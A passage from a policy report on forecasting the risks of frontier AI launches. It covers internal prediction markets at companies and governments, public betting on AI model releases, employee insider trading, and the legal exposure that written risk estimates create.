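Their main objection is that the estimates aren't good enough. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models while governments know more about who might attack. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. If an estimate multiplies six factors, lowering each by 10% cuts the total almost in half (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), and no single change would attract much attention.

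Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess different steps, so that nobody can easily manipulate the overall estimate. However, this would make it impossible to tell whether people who are pessimistic about one step are also pessimistic about another.

For now they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base launch decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. If a risk estimate exceeded its threshold, the company might have to inform its board or run further tests, but the estimate alone wouldn't determine whether it launched.

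The opposing argument is that every launch already depends on a risk estimate, even if nobody writes it down. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly through their choice of safeguards, so most outsiders can't tell what it is. In the earlier break-even example, a company that goes ahead either believes the launch adds less than two percentage points of risk or isn't counting everyone's losses. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company states its estimate.

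Koessler and colleagues write that companies necessarily accept some risk when they deploy a model, and give the example of a 0.01% increase in the chance of a biological weapon. People disagree about what writing down such a number adds. It would expose a careless judgement to criticism, but it could also make a guess look like a measurement.

The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. For now, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* would let a company describe the harm as a scenario and attach a probability instead of doing a full calculation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, which scores developers' policies, includes the same standard and gave one policy 0% on it because the policy stated no risk tolerance at all. The people who build quantitative models are also among the most cautious about using them, as SaferAI's warning about its own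 figures shows.

Work in 2026 has mostly supported that caution. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like. Nobody can list most of the ways a general-purpose AI model might fail, the way nuclear engineers can for a reactor. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and a risk model leaves out any attack that nobody listed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours numerical thresholds but says they are meaningful only if crossing one leads to a definite action.

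Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners spend less effort on estimating exact probabilities and more on preparing for plausible, severe scenarios. This is sensible advice for a government stockpiling vaccines, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a finished model.

The estimates are more useful to that company for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether to launch at all. In the invented ransomware example, the experts' estimates of the damage differed by a factor of eleven, but they agreed that filters would prevent 80% of what the AI added. Similarly, a panel that can't agree whether the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.005% or 1% may still agree on which of two sets of filters would reduce it more. The launch decision requires an estimate of the absolute risk, which is what the experts disagree about most.

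## What happened when companies and governments ran forecasting programmes

An accurate forecast changes nothing unless somebody reads it and acts on it. Companies have run internal prediction markets since about 1990, when Robin Hanson set one up for 18 people at a software start-up, according to Dan Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Some later programmes forecast better than the experts they competed with, but several of those still closed.

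### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

Three large firms shared the trading records of their internal markets with two economists. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, compared the prices with forecasts by the firms' own experts. (Cowgill had helped to set up Google's market.)

Google let all its staff trade, mainly on whether the company would meet quarterly goals such as a target number of Gmail users or a launch date. A third of its questions were for fun, to attract traders. Ford invited staff in marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly car sales and to predict which proposed features focus groups would like. Koch Industries, which refines oil and makes chemicals and building materials, picked 58 employees to forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events.

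| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Average trades per person | 48 | 10 | 220 |
| Squared error compared with the experts | 27% lower | 26% lower (car sales) | 8–9% lower |

Ford's experts were the hardest for a prediction market to beat, because the company planned production around their sales forecasts. But the comparison covers only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would arise by luck about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the expert forecast was only the range of likely outcomes that a specialist suggested when the organisers wrote the question. Those specialists may not have tried as hard as Ford's.

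Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, mostly about their own work. Contracts that paid out if a project finished on time traded roughly 24 percentage points too high. Markets on demand and product quality showed no clear bias, and those on outside news tended to be pessimistic. People who worked on a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet on its success. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and earned higher returns.

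The optimistic bias among Google's staff had disappeared by the end of the period, as traders gained experience and people with poor results dropped out. If an AI developer's staff were as optimistic as Google's were before then, a price of 80% for "the new filters will be ready by launch day" would mean a true chance of about 56%.

Ford's staff also overrated car features. When their opinions of a feature were mixed, it traded near even odds, but focus groups never liked these features enough. Ford later said that trading in this market had led it to drop a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner.

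That is one of the few documented decisions to result from a company market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test whether having a market made a goal more likely to succeed, by choosing at random which of Google's goals got one, but Google had too few suitable goals for any realistic effect to show up. There is therefore much better evidence that these markets forecast well than that they helped the companies running them.

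### Google's two attempts

Google's first prediction market, Prophit, opened in April 2005, and about a fifth of the staff placed bets over the next three years. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important new project, and traders expected it to fail again. At a company meeting, another executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management changed the plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter.

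Prophit closed in 2011 even though it was popular. Its founders had meant it to become a public product, but US gambling law was an obstacle. After their lobbying stalled, they struggled to get engineers, and most of them left. Cowgill later regretted that they had treated the internal market as a step towards a public product instead of a product in its own right.

Schwarz started a second market, Gleangen, in April 2020. Its early questions were about the pandemic, and several times traders gave a high probability to an office policy long before Google adopted it. By late 2022, about 15,000 people, or 8% of the staff, had placed a bet.

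Gleangen missed its biggest opportunity in AI. In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language-model teams ran a forecasting contest on technical milestones and on when Google would add the models to its products. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees who worked with Google's own models were much less surprised than its executives, the kind of gap in expectations that a prediction market is meant to close. But the contest's questions were about Google, and executives would have wanted to know when Microsoft would add a language model to Outlook, or how large the next GPT would be.

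Schwarz concludes that forecasts about competitors are much easier for a company to use than forecasts about its own projects. They don't threaten a colleague's project, and nobody has to reorganise a team to act on them. This is encouraging for release decisions, which often depend on what rivals will do.

Little is public about forecasting inside other AI developers. A member of Anthropic's technical staff announced in 2024 that the company had started an internal prediction market with a "focus on decision-makers". There is no public information on how accurate the market has been or whether anyone consults it before a launch.

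### The US intelligence community's market

In 2010 the US intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. One insider estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports by the time its funding ran out in 2020.

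To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 officials who knew the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won or the prediction market. They asked what such a programme would need to outlast its research stage, and sorted the answers under five explanations chosen beforehand. An answer could count towards more than one explanation.

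| Explanation | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| Analysts gained nothing by using the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 56% |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The platforms were hard to fit into the working day | 8% |
| People distrusted forecasts they could not follow | 8% |

Samotin and colleagues found most of these officials through their own contacts in forecasting, so the sample probably leans towards people who liked the idea and blamed the bureaucracy. Some of the answers they classified as lack of interest are complaints about the forecasts themselves. One official thought the tools made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said that big foreign policy choices rarely depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%.

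A difference that large can easily change a release decision. In the earlier break-even example, any added risk above two percentage points reversed it. AI developers may therefore have more use for precise probabilities than diplomats do, if forecasters can supply them.

### Cosmic Bazaar

The British government opened its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Officials, diplomats, police officers and spies forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and some allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, or only about eight each, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. By February 2023, the tournament had 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023), a public American programme that also served the intelligence community, had announced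 that the two programmes would compare forecasts on identical questions about science and technology.

The office that sets standards for British intelligence analysis ran Cosmic Bazaar, giving it an official home that the American market lacked. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) described it as a success and a sign that such programmes could last.

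It has since ended, though its work may resume at a London think tank, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, according to HUMINT's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. INFER moved to the research organisation RAND and has also closed, after collecting 200,901 forecasts. Its forecasters also wrote 183,752 explanations of their reasoning. Several American officials had said they would need such explanations before they could trust a forecast. Official backing and written explanations were not enough to keep the two programmes open, but programmes close for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that either one failed.

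### Questions that miss the decision

Michael Story, a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, argues in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* that forecasters like questions with a clear answer, and that these overlap only a little with the questions a government wants answered. In his example, forecasters would ask whether North Korea will test a certain kind of missile by a certain date, but the government wants to know how worried to be and what to do. An AI developer would have the same problem. It could easily settle whether a model will score above 90% on a hacking test, but its executives need to know how many more attacks will succeed if they release the model.

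Even a relevant forecast may not meet managers' needs. Schwarz offered Gleangen to the teams that forecast how much computing equipment Google should buy, where an overestimate could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that it would be more accurate. But they also needed forecasts they could explain, adjust and pass to other teams, and their process quietly determined which parts of the business got scarce equipment. A more accurate forecast from a crowd might have disrupted these arrangements.

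Organisers can keep forecasting questions relevant by starting from the decision. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, holds workshops where officials discuss a strategic problem and pick warning signs to watch, then turns those signs into forecasting questions. Before a launch, an organiser could ask the executives which answers would change their minds, and drop any question that none of them names.

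### The cost of questions

Someone has to write each question, close its loopholes and determine the answer. Schwarz wrote, forecast and resolved more than 1,000 questions in 18 months while also doing another job. Gleangen also let any employee write questions, but this usually went badly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. AI forecasters have made answers easier to produce, but more answers don't make a vague question clearer.

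Story puts the cost of an internal programme at six figures or more. That would be a lot for most firms, but $500,000 is only 0.25% of the $200 million launch in the break-even example. Schwarz uses a sensible test from *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021), which is whether the information is worth more than it costs to produce. Even a cheap programme fails that test if its forecasts never change a decision.

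### Thin participation

Most people don't enjoy forecasting. Story thinks a firm with 100,000 employees can still run a forecasting programme, because it needs only the hundred or so who are keenest. At that rate, a company of 5,000 would have about five keen forecasters.

Koch's experience suggests that a small group can be enough. Koch invited 58 people, and 57 took part. They kept trading for years, with no reward but recognition for the best performers, and their prices were well calibrated almost from the start. Koch's software used Hanson's market scoring rule, which suits small groups. Unlike Google, Koch picked people with relevant knowledge and made clear that management cared. But its questions were mostly about public economic data, and it may be harder to find 58 people who know much about an unreleased model.

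Adding people to a forecasting group also improves its forecasts less if the members talk to one another all day. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008) found in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other placed strongly correlated bets. A developer with room for 30 forecasters would do better to choose a few from each of several teams than to choose everyone who worked on the safety tests.

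### Managers on the record

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted an internal prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known debacle.

Managers may resist forecasting for several reasons. An executive who expects bad results may prefer that nobody measure them early. Management may already know about a problem and not want other staff to hear of it. A credible forecast of failure can also count as inside information, which creates legal duties for a listed company. In the intelligence community, one official thought middle managers would dread a system that kept "accounts of where they were inaccurate". Dardaman and Gupta similarly argue that experts risk their standing whenever they make a claim that others can check.

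This obstacle is likely to be severe at an AI developer. Suppose a panel gives a 15% chance of serious misuse, the chief executive launches anyway, and the misuse follows. The forecast will be the first document that investigators and lawyers ask for. The public would benefit from having that record, but the executive has a strong reason not to create it. A board could address this by commissioning the forecasts itself, so that the people whose plan is being assessed can't cancel them.

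### Staff who want the launch to go ahead

The evidence is mixed on whether employees tell their bosses what they want to hear. Google's staff bet heavily against an executive's own hiring goal, even though the market's prices appeared on the company's home page. But the people closest to a project tended to bet on its success.

Traders in Google's internal prediction market may have been overoptimistic because they wanted to impress their managers, or they may have sincerely believed their forecasts. When Google's share price rose by 2%, the market's prices for outcomes that were good for the company were three to four percentage points higher, and the effect disappeared within about two days. This looks more like a change of mood than a calculated attempt to please. Hiding traders' names from their managers helps if traders are afraid of displeasing them, but it doesn't correct sincere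 overconfidence.

At Google, well-informed people outside the project corrected for optimism by betting against the optimists. A developer could likewise choose a panel made up mostly of people who didn't build the model and have no targets that depend on its launch date. It would also need to word its questions neutrally, which Anthropic did not do in its survey about Opus 4.6.

### Secrecy

Google ran prediction markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals. It left out the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because markets on them would have created inside information.

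Schwarz encountered a clearer case of the same problem at Waymo, the self-driving car company, where he built a prediction market on safety measurements that departments kept to themselves. A vice-president told him that sharing this information across the company would help, then said that his own division's goal was to restrict it.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that markets can help when information must stay secret, because traders can show how confident they are without revealing why. This can protect an intelligence source, but it works less well for a weakness in an AI model's filters. Anyone who sees a sudden jump in the price of "someone will break the filters within a month" can infer that there is a weakness to find.

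Closing a market to outsiders can also make it less accurate. According to Ciocca and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, who had no access to secrets, outperformed the classified market by 25–30%. In forecasting world politics, good methods seem to have mattered more than classified information. Forecasting AI capabilities may be different, because a developer's staff can know a new model's test scores months before anyone else.

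Of the 18 officials who gave Samotin and colleagues a preference, nine wanted an unclassified platform, three wanted a classified one and six wanted both. Running both kinds seems right for an AI developer. A small group with full access could forecast how well the safeguards will hold, while a larger group of outsiders could forecast rivals' launches and criminals' behaviour without needing the company's secrets.

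### Dependence on one sponsor

The American market closed because no agency took it on permanently. The agency that developed it existed to do research and didn't see running a permanent service as its job. The National Intelligence Council, which advises on long-term questions, took the market over for a while and then handed it back.

A forecasting programme that depends on a "champion" is in trouble when that person leaves, as Prophit was when its founders moved on. Many of the officials nevertheless thought a programme needed a senior champion with a budget. Gleangen got as far as it did largely because of Schwarz, who once spent a weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. Before Google made Gleangen his full-time job, he spent one day a week on it, and none of the three managers he had in those years approved.

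Public criticism can also lead sponsors to close a programme. The US defence research agency DARPA launched a market on political events in 2003 and closed it the same year, after a public outcry about betting on national security. A market on deaths from a company's own product would attract similar headlines, though a poll that scores forecasters would probably attract fewer.

A written requirement to consider forecasts is more durable than the support of one advocate. Samotin and colleagues asked the officials whether analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it, and 60% said yes. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. An AI developer could put such a rule in its safety framework, requiring whoever approves a launch to explain in writing any disagreement with the panel's forecast. That would take more effort than ticking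 a box, though an executive could still write a bland explanation.

### Story's case against internal tournaments

Story nearly always advises organisations not to start a tournament or market, even when their leaders are keen. He thinks that forecasting enthusiasts are too quick to blame bureaucracy and ignorance, and that the product itself is often poor value.

He objects to the cost, the dull questions and the lack of willing participants, but his deeper objection is that tournaments cover only the questions someone thought to ask. He thinks forecasters are most useful when they warn of a danger nobody has noticed. He also argues that tournaments reveal more about the forecasters than about the future, and compares them to wrestling at the ancient Olympics, which showed who fought well but was no way to fight a battle. During the pandemic, the superforecasters he knew gave their most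 useful warnings in group chats and private briefings, not on the official platform.

Story makes exceptions for finding talented forecasters, and for subjects on which people have strong reasons to lie or are too emotional to think clearly. He acknowledges that he has an interest, because he runs the Swift Centre, which offers an alternative. Its proven forecasters study one large topic, break it into smaller conditional questions and explain their reasoning.

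One reader replied that his list could serve as a guide to building better programmes. The reader has a point, because his complaints about cost and popularity apply mainly to a permanent market open to everyone. Companies already pay people to forecast sales and delivery dates, and they can score those forecasts without setting up a game. Ford's sales market, which was close to this, did well.

A model launch also fits his exceptions fairly well, since staff may have money at stake or strong fears about it. But his point about unasked questions still applies, because a panel that forecast only the risks OpenAI officially tracks would have missed the behaviour that led the company to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An organiser could let members name a danger that isn't on the list and have the others forecast it.

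### A developer with weeks to spare

Final tests may end only a few weeks before launch. Google's traders took much longer than that to lose their bias, so a panel convened for a single launch would have no chance to learn. But Anthropic had major launches in February, April, June and September 2026. If the same people had answered the same ten questions before each one, by September they could have learned from up to 30 earlier forecasts, depending on how many had been settled.

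Reusing questions also saves most of the effort. Staff can write them months ahead, leaving blanks for the model's name, its filters and the release date. Thirty people who spend five minutes on each of ten questions use 25 hours of working time in total, which is trivial compared with the testing. Ciocca and colleagues recommend that governments use polls rather than markets. Polls suit a hurried company even better, because nobody has to keep trading as the test results come in.

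Secrecy becomes a bigger problem as the launch approaches, because only a few people see the latest results. The panel could wait for those results and read them together before answering, but the developer would have to choose its members early and clear them for access. This would also limit the panel to about the size of Koch's.

The human obstacles are harder to plan around. By the final weeks, the launch date is set, customers are waiting and several managers have staked their reputations on the launch. Forecasting couldn't remove this pressure. Good forecasts have also gone unused before. Schwarz, who went on to work at the forecasting platform Metaculus, wrote in Asterisk (2026) that the platform's thousands of well-calibrated forecasts had had "minimal institutional impact" in over ten years.

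A late warning can still stop a launch if the company has decided beforehand what would count as a warning. OpenAI had an internal standard for GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, and a forecast would need similar authority. Before testing begins, the executives could agree that a combined forecast above, say, 5% for a named harm triggers two more weeks of review, and include that time in the schedule. If the panel then forecasts 7%, nobody has to argue for a delay, because the schedule already allows for it.

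## Public betting on AI releases, insider trading and legal exposure

Anyone can bet on an AI company's next launch without the company's cooperation. According to Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses*, trading on AI markets totaled around $20 million in August 2025, and Kalshi's AI volume had grown tenfold since January. Public markets therefore have the money and traders that most internal markets lacked, but they also let an employee who knows a launch date profit by betting on it.

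### What people bet on

The busiest markets on AI releases are about dates. Accrue's *What day will OpenAI next release a new frontier model?* lists 24 contracts, nearly all for single days in December, with $10.1 million in total trading. The December 11 contract, which paid out, accounts for $9.2 million. On Manifold, which uses play money, *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* stood at 9%.

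Traders also bet on which AI is ahead. In the "Best AI This Month" market, they follow a leaderboard where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. A day trader made $10,000 in a few hours after noticing that others had misread a ranking in GPT-5's favour. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce human-level AI in the following year.

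People also bet on AI companies' finances. *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that by late October 2026, a Polymarket contract on the timing of Anthropic's first public share sale had drawn $6 million and another on its closing market value had drawn about $3 million. A smaller Polymarket market, *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, had $319,365 in trading, and its prices implied a chance of about 65% that the value would be between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion.

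None of these contracts concerns the harm a release might do. Traders like questions with quick, undisputed answers, and bets on a launch date are settled within hours. A contract on whether a government agency will blame a model for a $100 million cyberattack would tie up traders' money for months and might end in a dispute over the evidence.

Even the launch questions fit release decisions poorly. Polymarket's rules, which Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by September 15, 2026?* reproduces, count a model as released only when the general public can access it, and exclude "any form of private access". Manifold's question required only that some users have commercial access. If a developer chose to give commercial access to selected users rather than everyone, Manifold's market would settle but Polymarket's would stay open.

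### The odds on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI disclosed Astra on August 1, 2026. Six days later it paused some internal work on the model because of its hacking abilities. Sam Altman said the company needed "a little longer" to release it safely (Fiegerman, 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

Kalshi ran one set of contracts on the release of Astra under any name and another on the release of "a model called GPT-6 or greater". Hari's *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (2026), written for a betting site, followed both. The table combines those prices with mid-August prices from 蕃新聞's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世？* (2026) and Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?*. The deadlines and platforms differ between rows, so only large price movements are meaningful.

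| When | News from OpenAI | Astra released | Model named GPT-6 released |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Astra not yet announced | – | 78% by September 30 |
| Mid-August | Slowdown announced August 7 | 72% by September 30 | 43% by September 30 |
| September 1, evening | Astra rated Critical but "available soon" | 82% before September 18 | 49% before October 1 |
| September 2, 11 a.m. | Nothing new | At least 93% before September 18 | 19% before October 1 |
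| September 2, 3 p.m. | Nothing new | 97% before September 18 | 88% before October 1 |

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and paying subscribers "over the coming days" (Willison, 2026). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers, a plan Fried (2026) had reported two days earlier in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

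Traders correctly kept the odds of a September release fairly high through a public safety scare. Forecasters who answered a year ahead did worse. In autumn 2025, 16 people answered exmateriae's (2025) Metaculus question, *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, and their median answer was March 9, 2027. The range, shown alongside a related question in Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), began on September 26, 2026, three weeks after the actual launch.

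Dividing the GPT-6 price by the Astra price for the same deadline gives the implied chance that OpenAI would call the model GPT-6. On September 2, that chance rose from roughly 20% at 11 a.m. to about 89% (88 ÷ 98.5) in the afternoon. Most of the rise came in about 90 minutes, during which OpenAI published nothing. Hari concluded that the traders were reacting to one another and preferred the 39% estimate from six AI models that had access to the public record but not to prices.

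The market was right, though anyone who had consulted it at 11 a.m. would have been badly misled. On that one question, an 89% forecast has a Brier score of 0.01 and a 39% forecast has a score of 0.37. Somebody may have known the name and traded on it, or the traders may have guessed and been lucky. Nobody has established which.

### Who could have used the price

OpenAI could learn little from odds on a release date it would choose itself, although a sudden jump might have prompted its security staff to look for a leak. The odds were more useful to competitors. In mid-August, Polymarket gave Astra a 59% chance of release by September 15 and a 72% chance by the end of September, so a rival planning an October launch could assume that Astra would probably be released first. Anthropic's promises about matching competitors' safeguards also depend on this kind of judgement about competitors.

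These prices did not show how dangerous the model was. A 72% chance of release by September 30 could mean that traders expected the safeguards to work, or that they expected OpenAI to launch whether or not the safeguards worked, and those beliefs have opposite implications for public safety.

### Staff who bet on what they know

Early in 2026, OpenAI told its staff that it had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of WIRED's original report.

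The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, going back to March 2023, as suspected insider trades. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new account appeared two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, bet that he would return, made more than $16,000 and never traded again.

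The best-documented case involves Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer whom US prosecutors charged in May 2026 with fraud and money laundering over bets on the company's annual list of top searches. *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises the allegations, which no court has yet tested. Spagnuolo allegedly used an internal tool to look up the confidential results, staked about $2.75 million on some 25 contracts, changed the bets when the internal data changed, and made about $1.2 million.

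Trading patterns alone are weaker evidence than they look. In Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), researchers sorted 12,355 Polymarket accounts that had made large bets on unlikely outcomes. They singled out 152 that had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2%, according to The Straits Times' *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*. But the researchers had picked these accounts partly for their success, so a high win rate was bound to follow, and they accept that some may simply have been lucky. Their filter also missed a soldier whom prosecutors accuse of betting on a secret raid, because he had built up his position slowly. (He has pleaded not guilty.)

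A newspaper made a similar inference in November 2026 about a trader's winning bets on Senate elections. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined the trader's wider history and found other explanations. An employer that dismissed people because of such patterns would sometimes dismiss innocent people.

### What employers forbid

Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) reported in March that few of the more than 100 organisations Semafor had asked had explicit rules. OpenAI was an exception, having changed its policy to ban bets based on confidential information shortly before it dismissed the employee. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple disclosed restrictions on its staff in a filing that November.

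Goldman Sachs bars staff from trading contracts on financial markets and political events that could create a conflict of interest, but lets them bet on sport, according to The Standard's *Wall Street banks rule on staff betting on prediction markets, sources say*. Repeat offenders can lose their jobs and their winnings.

A ban on whole categories of contracts, such as all those about AI developers, is easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule because an investigator only has to show that the employee placed the bet. Under OpenAI's rule, the investigator also has to show what the employee knew and that the bet relied on it. Neither rule stops an employee from tipping off a friend. Exchanges can help a little. Sidley notes that one large platform announced in June that it would make some users verify their employer before trading in the riskier markets.

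### Accuracy and what it costs

Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for anyone who wants information, since it can only make prices more accurate. This is right about a single trade, but the insider's winnings come from people who did not know the answer. If those people eventually tire of losing and leave, the insider has nobody to trade with and the price stops reflecting what the insider knows.

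Insider bets can also reveal a developer's release plans to its rivals. The Straits Times reports that, hours before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, an automated trader and a wealthy trader copied a suspected insider's bet, staking $200,000 and $100,000 respectively. If speculators can spot such a bet within hours, a rival AI company can too, and it might bring its own launch forward in response.

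Betting can also give employees a financial reason to hurry or delay a release. At the end of August, a contract on GPT-6 arriving before October cost about 46 cents. An engineer who bought 50,000 of them for $23,000 would have gained $27,000 if the model launched in time and lost the whole stake if a safety review delayed it past the deadline. A colleague who bet against the launch would have profited from a delay, and so from raising a false alarm that caused one. Staff whose shares depend on a successful launch already have a conflict of interest, but a bet ties the money to a particular date.

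### Moving a thin market

On August 15, Polymarket's contract on GPT-6 being released by September 15 stood at 21 cents, with $10.64 traded in total. Buyers had to pay 20 cents more than sellers could get, so any consensus could have been anywhere in a wide range. Open orders totaled about $1,100, so a few hundred dollars would probably have moved the price a long way.

Somebody might think it worth the money to manipulate a market's price. A company about to sell shares might want to appear ahead of its competitors, and an opponent of a launch might want to make a disaster look likely. Other traders can profit by correcting a false price in a busy market, but in one with very few traders it may last for days, long enough for a journalist to quote it.

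Public statements can move a prediction market's price for less money than trading would take. After GPT-5 came out, Elon Musk posted a series of messages praising his company's Grok model, and the price of a bet on Grok rose more than 500% within hours before losing nearly all of the gain. Whether or not Musk believed what he wrote, a spike like this could mislead someone who reads the price as a measure of Grok's quality.

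### Whether markets let the public see inside

People who think developers are too secretive may welcome leaks. A short post, *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, argues that markets could keep the public and policymakers informed about what is happening inside AI companies, because they reveal what insiders know. It suggests subsidising markets on the most important questions. It also concedes that some information is dangerous to leak, that people may behave worse if they expect exposure, and that staff could use their better information to get richer at everyone else's expense.

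Markets can inform the public when the question is a good one. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026, the market's estimate of the chance that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Astral Codex Ten inferred that the damage was slight. But that question was about money, and the information leaked from AI companies through markets so far appears to be limited to dates, a product name and a chief executive's return, none of which would help a citizen judge whether a model is safe.

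A subsidy could pay for better questions, such as whether a developer will report a model over a given capability threshold by a given date. But the employees who could best answer them would be breaking their contracts, and perhaps the law, by trading. An outside body that wants their views would do better to survey them confidentially.

### Commodities law

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates swaps, which include contracts that pay out on events with financial or economic consequences. In the Google case, it alleges that Polymarket's contracts were swaps. Sidley thinks this claim may be hard to defend, because a list of popular searches mainly affects Google's own revenue, while the fall of Venezuela's president, which the soldier bet on, could move oil prices. The launch of a leading AI model looks closer to the Venezuela example, since it can move the shares of chipmakers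 and software companies.

Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, but they must then show that the secret was the employer's property. In July 2025, a US appeals court overturned a conviction over information about which digital artworks a website would feature on its home page, because the information had too little commercial value of its own. A launch date should pass that test more easily, because competitors can plan around it. Proving its value burdens the employer, however. Sidley warns that investigators may demand internal documents and witnesses, and examine the company's revenue model and strategy as well as the employee's trades.

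The same law limits what a developer can do internally. Ordinary people may trade swaps only on a registered exchange, so a company that let staff bet their own money on its launches could be running an illegal exchange. A market that offers only points or recognition, as Koch's did, largely avoids this problem because traders stake nothing. A scored poll resembles a financial contract even less.

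### After a developer sells shares

Securities law forbids insiders from trading a company's shares on important information that the public lacks. The ban also applies to private companies, but a public listing gives thousands of employees an easy way to break it. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), whether information about an uncertain event is important enough for the ban to apply depends on the event's size and its probability, which a forecasting panel estimates.

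If a panel at a company worth $1.75 trillion put the chance of a disastrous launch at 5%, and the disaster would wipe out $200 billion of the company's value, the expected loss would be $10 billion, or about 0.6% of that value. Lawyers could argue either way about whether investors would care. A cautious company would bar the panel's members, including any outside experts, from selling shares until the launch was over, and would therefore keep the panel small.

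The company's public statements also become riskier. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in the documents for a share sale can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that told investors it considered serious misuse unlikely, when its own panel had put the probability at 15%, would risk a lawsuit. It could avoid this by publishing the forecast or by never asking for one, and its lawyers may well prefer the second option.

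### A written probability in court

Companies have reason to fear that their internal risk calculations will be used against them in court. In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey multiplied 500 deaths a year in fuel fires by $200,000 per death and divided the total by 41 million cars, which came to $2.40 per car. Lawyers for burn victims later presented the memo as proof that the company had put a price on its customers' lives. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded six of the victims $4.9 billion, which a judge cut to about $1.2 billion.

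The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such documents in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). Nearly 500 adults eligible for jury service read versions of a case in which a carmaker had decided against a safety improvement, in some versions after weighing its cost against the lives at stake. The analysis did not protect the company from punishment. Companies that had put a higher value on each life tended to face larger awards, apparently because the mock jurors used that figure as a starting point for the award.

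The participants read short summaries about cars on their own, without a trial or jury deliberation. But the break-even rule for a release has the same structure as Ivey's memo. "Launch, because $200 million is more than 1% of $10 billion" would look terrible after a disaster, even if the reasoning were sound. A forecast alone is less inflammatory because it doesn't put a price on people. But it still shows that the company knew of the danger, and juries can award punitive damages against a company that knowingly disregarded a serious risk.

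### The risk of having no estimate

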